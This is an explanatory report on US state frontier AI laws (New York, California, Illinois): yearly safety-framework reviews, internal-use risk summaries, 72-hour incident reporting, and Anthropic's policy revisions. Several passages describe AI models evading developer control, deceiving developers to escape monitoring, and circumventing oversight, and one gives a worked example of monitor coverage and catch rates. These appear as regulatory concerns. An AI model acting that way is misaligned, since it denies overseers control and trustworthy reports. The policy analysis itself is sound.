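# Duties of frontier AI developers after release: safety reviews, regular reports and 72-hour incident reporting

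## What the duties are, who owes them and under which laws

Frontier AI developers train the largest general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Several governments now impose legal duties on these companies that continue after a model is released. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

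The American laws create three main duties after release. A large developer must review its frontier AI framework, its published plan for assessing and reducing the risk of a catastrophe, at least once a year. It must also send a state office a summary of any assessment it has made of the risks from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, and three of them involve actual harm.

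### Why a check before release is not enough

All three states also require a public report when a model comes out. That report can become outdated, because the model on sale in December may differ a good deal from the one the company tested in January. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an earlier bill that never became law, listed ways to change what a model can do without building a new one: fine-tuning it (further training on additional data), giving it access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. Customers can make some of these changes themselves.

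Under current laws, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. But each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial, so a series of small changes could leave the original assessment out of date without triggering a new report.

Testing before release is also limited by what the testers think to look for. Once a model has many users, some will find abilities that the developer missed, and some will misuse known ones. Legislators in California and New York had this in mind. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now in force, describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. They name the dangers as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, arising from malicious use as well as malfunction. New York's findings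 give the possible emergence of advanced capabilities as a reason for prompt reports.

A release check may come too late for internal use, or never come at all. These laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that trains a model and then uses it on its own code for six months has not deployed it and does not have to publish a report on it. But a model used internally may have access to valuable systems, and the laws specifically mention the risk that such a model circumvents oversight. This is why large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and send in the regular summaries.

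### Which models and which companies

The three states share their definitions almost word for word. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, so a model that starts just below the threshold can cross it later.

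The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. At that rate, a fixed threshold will not track the frontier for long. It could also miss dangerous models that fall below it. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

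A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a company can qualify before its model is finished. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the definition excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a model it rents has no duties under these laws, even if harm happens through its assistant. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is most likely excluded too, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, but a very large fine-tuning run could change that.

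A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding this status by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Revenue is still a fairly crude measure. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model well above the threshold and still not count as large. A company that first passes 500 million dollars in 2027 becomes large only in January 2028.

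What all this machinery is meant to prevent is *catastrophic risk*. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
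- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

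This threshold is high. An attack that injured forty people and destroyed little property would fall below it. So would a hundred thefts of $50 million each, $5 billion in total, if each was a separate incident. The causation standard, however, is lower than New York's legislators first proposed, because a material contribution is now sufficient. Earlier drafting would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

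### What small and large developers owe

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model that includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

The remaining duties fall only on large developers. They must write, publish and follow a framework, review it yearly, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. They must add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also submit the regular summaries on internal use. In New York, they must also file a disclosure statement every two years that names their owners and contact people, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.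 Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

Under this division, smaller companies must recognise a critical safety incident and report it on time, but only large developers must maintain a documented process for identifying one. The penalty clauses in all three states also name only large developers, so smaller companies have a duty to report but no listed fine for ignoring it.

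Developers can't easily avoid these laws by locating elsewhere. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Crowell & Moring conclude that the three laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* that the word "operating" alone would create a de facto national standard.

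### The laws side by side

The Illinois column below comes from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. Its framework and audit requirements begin a year after the rest.

| | New York: RAISE Act | California: SB 53 | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones | The same | The same |
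| Yearly framework review | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers; the framework duty starts on 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries on internal use | Large developers, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify | Large developers, every three months or on an agreed schedule |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers, within 72 hours | All frontier developers, within 15 days | All frontier developers, within 72 hours |
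| Yearly independent audit | None | None | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, except as shown |

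In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The later start in Illinois probably makes little difference to the framework, since a large developer with models in California should already have one. The incident reports are more of a burden, because from January 2027 a single event could require filings with four offices in three states, with California's due up to twelve days after the others.

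The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws because all of them generally require developers to assess and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks. Incident reporting is among the common obligations, but the EU defines a "serious incident" differently from a critical safety incident, so an event reportable under New York law may not be reportable under EU law, or the reverse.

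### How New York's law reached its present form

The 72-hour period is older than any of the laws in the table. It was in SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required a developer to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. New York's present law has nearly the same wording. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly review and a yearly independent audit, and banned developers from releasing a model, or using it for more than training and evaluation, where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

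Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He then convened a working group on frontier models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It omitted SB 1047's audit requirement and ban, and extended the incident-reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days.

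New York's legislators took up much of what Newsom had rejected. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, required large developers to have a safety and security protocol (the forerunner of the framework) and to review it every year. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), it also forbade them to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to disclose each safety incident within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

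Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but negotiated a chapter amendment (a second bill that revises the first) with legislators. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with a new one. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the result as closer to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds.

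The RAISE Act no longer forbids developers to release a model because it is too dangerous. The closest remaining provision requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which prevents such a release only if the company has committed there to holding the model back. The Act also no longer requires developers to keep test records that would allow the tests to be repeated. The maximum penalties are also a tenth of what they were. The statute now allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, whereas the 2025 version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, an online summary.

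Accounts differ on when the yearly audit was dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed it among the duties in the law that Hochul signed in December. But MultiState reported that, after concerns about the audit's cost and effectiveness, legislators had removed it, along with protection for employees who flag risks, before the bill went to the governor. Baker McKenzie's list of duties in the bill sent to Hochul also contains no audit. MultiState's version seems more likely because it describes the removal. Either way, the law that takes effect in 2027 does not require one.

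New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsors emphasized the contrast with California's 15 days. The comparison is fair, but New York's deadline now covers fewer events. In the 2025 version, as Davis Wright Tremaine described it, a safety incident included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so most serious near misses would have been reportable. Now a developer must report within 72 hours mainly when people have already been hurt or the damage is already enormous. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

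Illinois then adopted New York's deadline and brought back the audit requirement. SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Large developers will have to retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

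## How to carry out a yearly review of a safety framework

Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, a large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework every year. It must publish and justify a change within 30 days only if the change is a "material modification". California's rule is the same and already in force, so a framework published on 1 January 2026 is due for its first review by the start of 2027. A developer that reviews its framework and finds nothing to change has complied, so the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) slightly overstates the requirement when it describes a duty to review and update the framework every year.

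People outside the company may not know whether a developer has done its yearly review, because the Act does not require it to publish or file anything about a review that changes nothing. The Act also doesn't define "material" or prescribe a method for the review. A missed review isn't on the list of violations that carry a fine, although the Attorney General could probably pursue a developer that had promised yearly reviews in its framework and then skipped one. The usefulness of the review therefore depends largely on how the developer chooses to do it.

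### The ten subjects

A New York framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten subjects. California's list is identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so one review can serve both states. The left-hand column below lists the subjects named in the Act, and the right-hand column lists checks based on one reasonable reading of what reviewing each subject would involve.

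| Subject | What a review would check |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards changed during the year, and the developer's reason for adopting or ignoring each change |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Whether any current model has reached a threshold, and whether the tests can still tell |
| Mitigations | Whether each safeguard still works against the people now trying to defeat it |
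| Decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Whether the assessment came before each decision, and whether later evidence supports the decision |
| Use of third parties | What outside evaluators could see, what they found and what the developer did about it |
| Updates to the framework | Whether any of the year's model changes should have counted as a substantial modification |
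| Security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Intrusions and attempted intrusions, results of simulated attacks, and who has access now |
| Critical safety incidents | Whether staff can get a practice incident to the right person well inside 72 hours |
| Internal governance | Whether the people responsible did what the framework assigns to them, and what happened to staff complaints |
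| Risks from internal use | What systems the models can reach compared with a year ago, and whether monitoring catches deliberate test cases |

The part of the framework that covers internal use probably goes out of date fastest, because a company can give a model access to its code, then its servers, then the training of the next model, without a release.

### Doing the review

A reviewer first needs a cut-off date, so that new results don't keep changing the assessment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses one for its published risk reports. Under its voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

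The reviewer then gathers what the company has learned since the last review: new capability tests, evidence of how customers use and misuse the models, safeguard failures, incidents, near misses and outside evaluations. Developers rarely have to report near misses, so the yearly review may be the only time anyone formally reviews them together. The reviewer also treats old test results with some suspicion, because a weak result may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

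The developer then compares each model with the thresholds. Ideally each model is clearly above or below them, but Anthropic (2026) reports substantial uncertainty about whether some of its models had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

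Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, which seems right. A reviewer should also write down what result would settle the matter, because otherwise the answer can be "we can't rule it out" every year.

Mitigations that passed last year's review need to be assessed again even if they have not changed, because they may no longer be sufficient. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and the number of such requests rises during the year from 1,000 to 50,000. The filter now lets through 500 instead of 10. If the model has also become more capable, each of those 500 answers may be more useful to the person asking. Signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work.

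The record of the review should give the evidence for each conclusion, the name of whoever decided, and any disagreement. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive receives staff criticism of a draft risk report along with the draft, before approving it. The report must also discuss whether decisions made since the previous report to use certain models internally still look reasonable, given what the company has learned. Both practices would suit a yearly framework review. Revisiting past decisions takes little effort and is a good way to check the company's judgment.

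Finally, the developer publishes any material change. New York's law allows it to redact trade secrets, details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything other laws require it to withhold. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A marked-up comparison of the old and new versions would help readers, though the law doesn't require one. The law also doesn't require advance notice, so a weaker framework could apply for up to 30 days before the public sees it. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect.

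### Telling a review from a re-signing

A company could technically comply with the law by changing only the date on last year's framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asks whether the law's transparency reports will become boilerplate, and the same could happen to frameworks. Compliance is also hard to check from outside. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, describing the law as a system in which companies design their own practices and government bodies check their claims. But it lists how much detail frameworks should contain among the choices California has yet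 to make.

The most persuasive sign of a real review is that it found something wrong. Anthropic's self-review of October 2024 listed four shortfalls against its own policy:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after its three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
- It omitted the basic testing techniques mentioned above from some evaluations.
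- It had not designed the evaluations in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

These lapses are small, embarrassing and specific, as one would expect from a company that had actually looked for them. Anthropic judged that none had posed more than minimal risk. But an honest review can also loosen standards, and several of the remedies relaxed the rules. Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months, and it dropped the fixed margin because it didn't know how to measure it.

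Targets with dates are also useful, because outsiders can compare them with results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals that the company has finished or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company said it was moderately confident of success. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, so this is weaker than an independent check, but preserving the original wording prevents the company from quietly changing the target afterwards.

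Other evidence would be harder to fake: test results more recent than the previous review, a safeguard strengthened or a release delayed because of the findings, and an outside reviewer who saw the underlying material. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main steps of its procedures. The check does not cover whether the company's conclusions were correct.

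### Is once a year often enough?

A yearly review is probably too infrequent to keep up with changes in the models themselves. One common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so the best model could go from finishing two-hour tasks at one review to sixteen-hour tasks at the next. With a doubling time of seven months, closer to the average over 2019 to 2025, it would still more than triple. Task length isn't a measure of danger, and a model can get much better at programming without getting better at biology. Still, the best models could be well below a capability threshold at one review and well past it by the next.

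Reviewing every six months would cut the growth between reviews to just under threefold, and reviewing every three months would cut it to about 1.7 times. Anthropic tried a three-month interval but dropped it, saying that frequent deadlines forced its teams to keep running evaluations when they should have been improving them. This concern has some merit, because if a serious test of biological risk takes several months, a quarterly review mostly repeats the quick tests, which models already pass.

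Event triggers avoid some of this by tying the work to changes in the models. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic repeated its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in efficiency) or after six months' worth of improvements made after training. Under its current policy, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it is using internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed.

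State law requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but this requirement doesn't oblige the developer to review its framework. The developer chooses its own criteria for when an event should prompt a review and describes them in the framework. Sensible criteria would include a serious safeguard failure, an incident, an outside finding that contradicts the company's own tests, and a decision to give models access to more sensitive systems.

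Event triggers work only if somebody notices the event and admits that it counts. Twelve monthly updates that each improve performance by 5 per cent compound to an improvement of about 80 per cent, and perhaps none of them would look substantial by itself. A fixed date catches this kind of drift, so the yearly review makes sense as a backstop, with capability tests and mitigations on a faster schedule that depends on what the company is building.

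The EU Code of Practice combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. It is voluntary and covers providers of the general-purpose models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must assess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern that it is inadequate or that they aren't following it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they must also go through the whole risk management process around major deployment decisions, such as a release in the EU or a significant update. The Code also requires signatories to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

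This is more demanding than the American rule, mainly because doubts about whether the company is following its framework can trigger an earlier assessment. In New York a developer must comply with its framework, but the review clause doesn't mention compliance, so a company could read it as covering only the framework's text. Developers who want one document for both Europe and the United States could start from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, based mainly on the Code.

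### Nuclear plants and medicines

Regulators in other fields have long required companies to reassess products already in use. *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out one of the more thorough procedures and recommends a review about every ten years.

The operator and the regulator first agree on the scope of the review and the standards that will apply. The operator then examines 14 "safety factors", including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, ageing, the analysis of possible accidents, experience at other plants, the organisation's safety culture, and emergency planning. It compares each with current standards and lists the strengths and shortcomings. It then assesses all the findings together, because several minor weaknesses may combine into a serious one. Finally, the operator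 draws up a dated plan of improvements, and the regulator reviews the results. In many countries, the results inform the decision on whether the plant may keep running.

A ten-year interval would be far too long for AI. At one doubling every four months, ten years would bring thirty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a billion, though the trend shouldn't be extrapolated that far. The interval works for a reactor because the reactor changes slowly and because inspections and event reports continue between reviews.

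Two features of nuclear reactor reviews would transfer well to frontier AI. The first is the global assessment, which considers the findings together. A slightly weaker filter, slightly broader internal access and a slightly more capable model could each pass a separate check but together pose too much risk. The second is the use of outside standards. A reactor built in the 1980s is assessed against today's standards, which its operator doesn't write. A frontier developer measures itself against thresholds that it wrote and can change during the same review.

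Drug companies work to a much shorter cycle. They write periodic benefit-risk evaluation reports under E2C(R2), a 2012 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and industry agree on common technical rules. The company sets a "data lock point", the cutoff date for data in the report. It estimates how many patients have taken the medicine, lists any safety action that it or a regulator has taken, and evaluates each "signal", a hint of a new or changed risk. It then weighs the benefits against the risks, using both the latest period and everything known since the medicine's first approval, and proposes any changes, such as a new warning. The report is due within 70 days of the lock point if it covers a year or less, and within 90 days otherwise.

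Patient numbers matter because twenty cases of liver damage among a thousand patients is a far higher rate than twenty among ten million. AI developers could similarly report safeguard failures alongside the volume of use. They could also copy how drug companies handle signals. A company has to carry each signal forward as new, ongoing or closed, so it can't drop an awkward finding between one report and the next.

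By default, the EU requires these reports every six months for a medicine's first two years on the market, yearly for the next two and every three years after that, so scrutiny decreases as experience with the medicine grows. On the same logic, a developer that replaces its best model several times a year would never move to a yearly interval for its newest models, because each would be replaced during the first stage.

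### When a review weakens the framework

State law doesn't require a review to leave the framework at least as strong as it was, although everything above assumes that it will. A developer that raises a threshold or drops a safeguard has to publish and justify the change, but it doesn't need an official to accept the justification.

The best-known recent case is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and most readers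 took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 removed that language and divided the old commitments into a modest set that Anthropic would keep whatever its competitors did and a more ambitious set that it now only recommends for the whole industry. Protection against the theft of model weights by hostile states moved into the second set.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it hard to persuade others that a dangerous point had arrived. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research institute RAND that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". Its underlying argument was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the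 least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund also cite Anthropic's argument that the old design gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

They also object that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn far more scrutiny than publishing a frank report. They add that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

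Even so, Williams and Freund are fairly positive about the new policy. The old promise always had an escape clause. In the first version it applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, also emphasises that the company could always revise the policy, though he concedes that it could easily seem like a binding commitment. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest weaker policy to a strong one that the company wouldn't follow. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and introduced regular risk reports.

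The competition argument is a reasonable defence of dropping burdensome commitments, but it does much less to explain why easier ones are missing. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted either and stayed at the frontier.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgments more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

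Anthropic revised the wording again in April and July. Under the July version, a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count as the required acceleration, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without speeding up.

None of this proves bad faith. Anthropic gave its verdict under the old wording before changing it, which is the right order, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the policy didn't require one. But a threshold that moves as models approach it does little to restrain anyone. To guard against this, the company could state in its yearly review how its current models would fare under both the old and new wording.

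State law would probably not have applied to the rewrite in any case. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also has a separate framework, which it designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Crowell & Moring report. The yearly review and the 30-day justification apply only to the document that fulfils the law, so a company can rewrite a more ambitious voluntary policy without either. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers what the company says about both documents.

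Critics dislike this arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its scaling policy and complained that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

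One advantage of the legal document is that the company can't narrow the range of risks it covers. Version 3.0 of the scaling policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, along with its references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, so a framework that ignored them would not comply, but the law sets no similar minimum for thresholds and safeguards.

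Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, though no rule forced it to. Amodei also called for a law that would require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block them if the risks were unacceptable. Because such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, it would remove Anthropic's main reason for weakening the policy in February.

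## Quarterly summaries, annual reports and outside audits

Amodei's proposed law would let regulators act before a company uses a dangerous model internally. Current law only requires a large developer to periodically send the state a confidential summary of such risks. This summary is easy to confuse with the other documents the state laws require. The table covers the New York documents and the Illinois audit.

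| Document | Who produces it | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | By the day a new or substantially modified model comes out | Telling the public about the model |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Telling DIGIT about risks from models used inside the company |
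| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes | Identifying the company, its owners and its contact people |
| Annual report | DIGIT | Every year from 1 January 2028 | Telling the governor and legislators about incidents and possible changes to the law |
| Independent audit (Illinois only) | An outside auditor | Every year from 1 January 2028 | Checking the developer's compliance |

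In New York, the state office must produce an annual report, but developers don't have to write their own. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have come closer to requiring one from developers. Each year, a senior officer of the company would have had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General, with an assessment of the harm the model could cause and of the risk that the company's safety protocol was insufficient. Among the laws the three states have enacted, the nearest equivalent is the Illinois audit, which an outside party carries out.

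### The transparency report

A developer must publish its transparency report on its website before or when it releases the model. The report must include basic facts about the model and a way for the public to contact the company. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the Act's present text, allows a developer to meet this duty with a system card, the document of test results and safety findings that the major laboratories already publish when they launch a model.

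The duty probably adds little paperwork for those laboratories. It mainly bars them from skipping the document or publishing it late. New York's legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them were giving consistent and sufficient information.

The report has to contain fairly little. For example, a large developer has to say how far outside evaluators took part, but it can answer "not at all." The ban on misleading statements gives the report some force, although it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

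A system card also describes a model as it was at launch, and the law requires no public report on a model that a company uses only internally. The internal-use summary is meant to fill this gap, at least for officials.

### Does the law require an assessment at all?

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a large developer to send DIGIT "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read alone, this doesn't oblige the developer to assess anything, so if it made no assessment between January and March, it would have nothing to summarise in April.

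News reports tend to describe a stronger requirement than the legal text does. WRFA, a local radio station, listed "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks" among developers' required filings. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) is closer to the text, but still assumes each company will have an assessment to summarise every three months.

A large developer's obligation to assess catastrophic risk from internal use comes from its framework, which must describe in detail how it assesses and manages that risk, and how it reviews its assessments when it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must then follow the framework. Writing that it does not assess this risk would hardly satisfy these requirements, and a developer that promised quarterly assessments in its framework but made none could be fined for breaking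 it.

The law requires some assessment but lets the developer decide how often and how thoroughly to do it. A company that commits to one assessment a year could comply fully and have nothing new to send in three of the four quarters.

The wording also creates a bad incentive, because a company that studies its internal use every week has more to summarise, and more to explain if something later goes wrong, than one that does so once a year. Staff might learn to keep awkward findings in meeting notes and avoid calling anything an "assessment".

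DIGIT could ask developers to file every quarter, even when they have made no new assessment. A developer in that position would say so, give the date of its last assessment and describe how its internal use had changed since. It isn't clear that DIGIT could require this, because the Act mentions only summaries of assessments. But developers have a reason to file voluntarily, because a quarter with no new assessment would otherwise look much like a missed filing.

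### What a useful summary contains

The Act specifies what an incident report must contain, but not what an internal-use summary must contain. In a perfunctory summary, a company might state only that it assessed the risk from internal use in line with its framework, found its safeguards appropriate and will continue to monitor the risk. It could send the same paragraph every quarter, even if it had meanwhile put a new model in charge of its training runs.

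A useful summary would give an official who has never visited the company enough information to disagree with its conclusion. That would probably require:

- every frontier model in internal use, released or not, with the date on which staff began using it and the rough scale of use;
- the systems each model can reach, what it can do there without a person's approval, and what has changed since the last summary;
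- the ways in which the company thinks a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including by circumventing oversight, and the evidence on each;
- how much of the models' activity the company monitors, and how well the monitoring works;
- incidents and near misses, including those that fall below the reporting threshold;
- what the company still doesn't know, what it decided to do and who made the decision.

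Numbers make a quarterly summary much more informative. Suppose automated monitoring covers 95 per cent of the actions an unreleased model takes on a company's systems in one quarter. Staff plant 40 examples of forbidden behaviour in the monitored part, and the monitor catches 34, or 85 per cent. The chance of catching a real case is then about 0.95 × 0.85, or 81 per cent, so roughly one in five would go unnoticed.

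Even this is optimistic if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted examples, or more likely in the 100,000 actions that nobody monitors. An official who had these figures, rather than just a statement that "our monitoring is robust", could ask what happens in the unmonitored part and why the company considers the overall rate acceptable.

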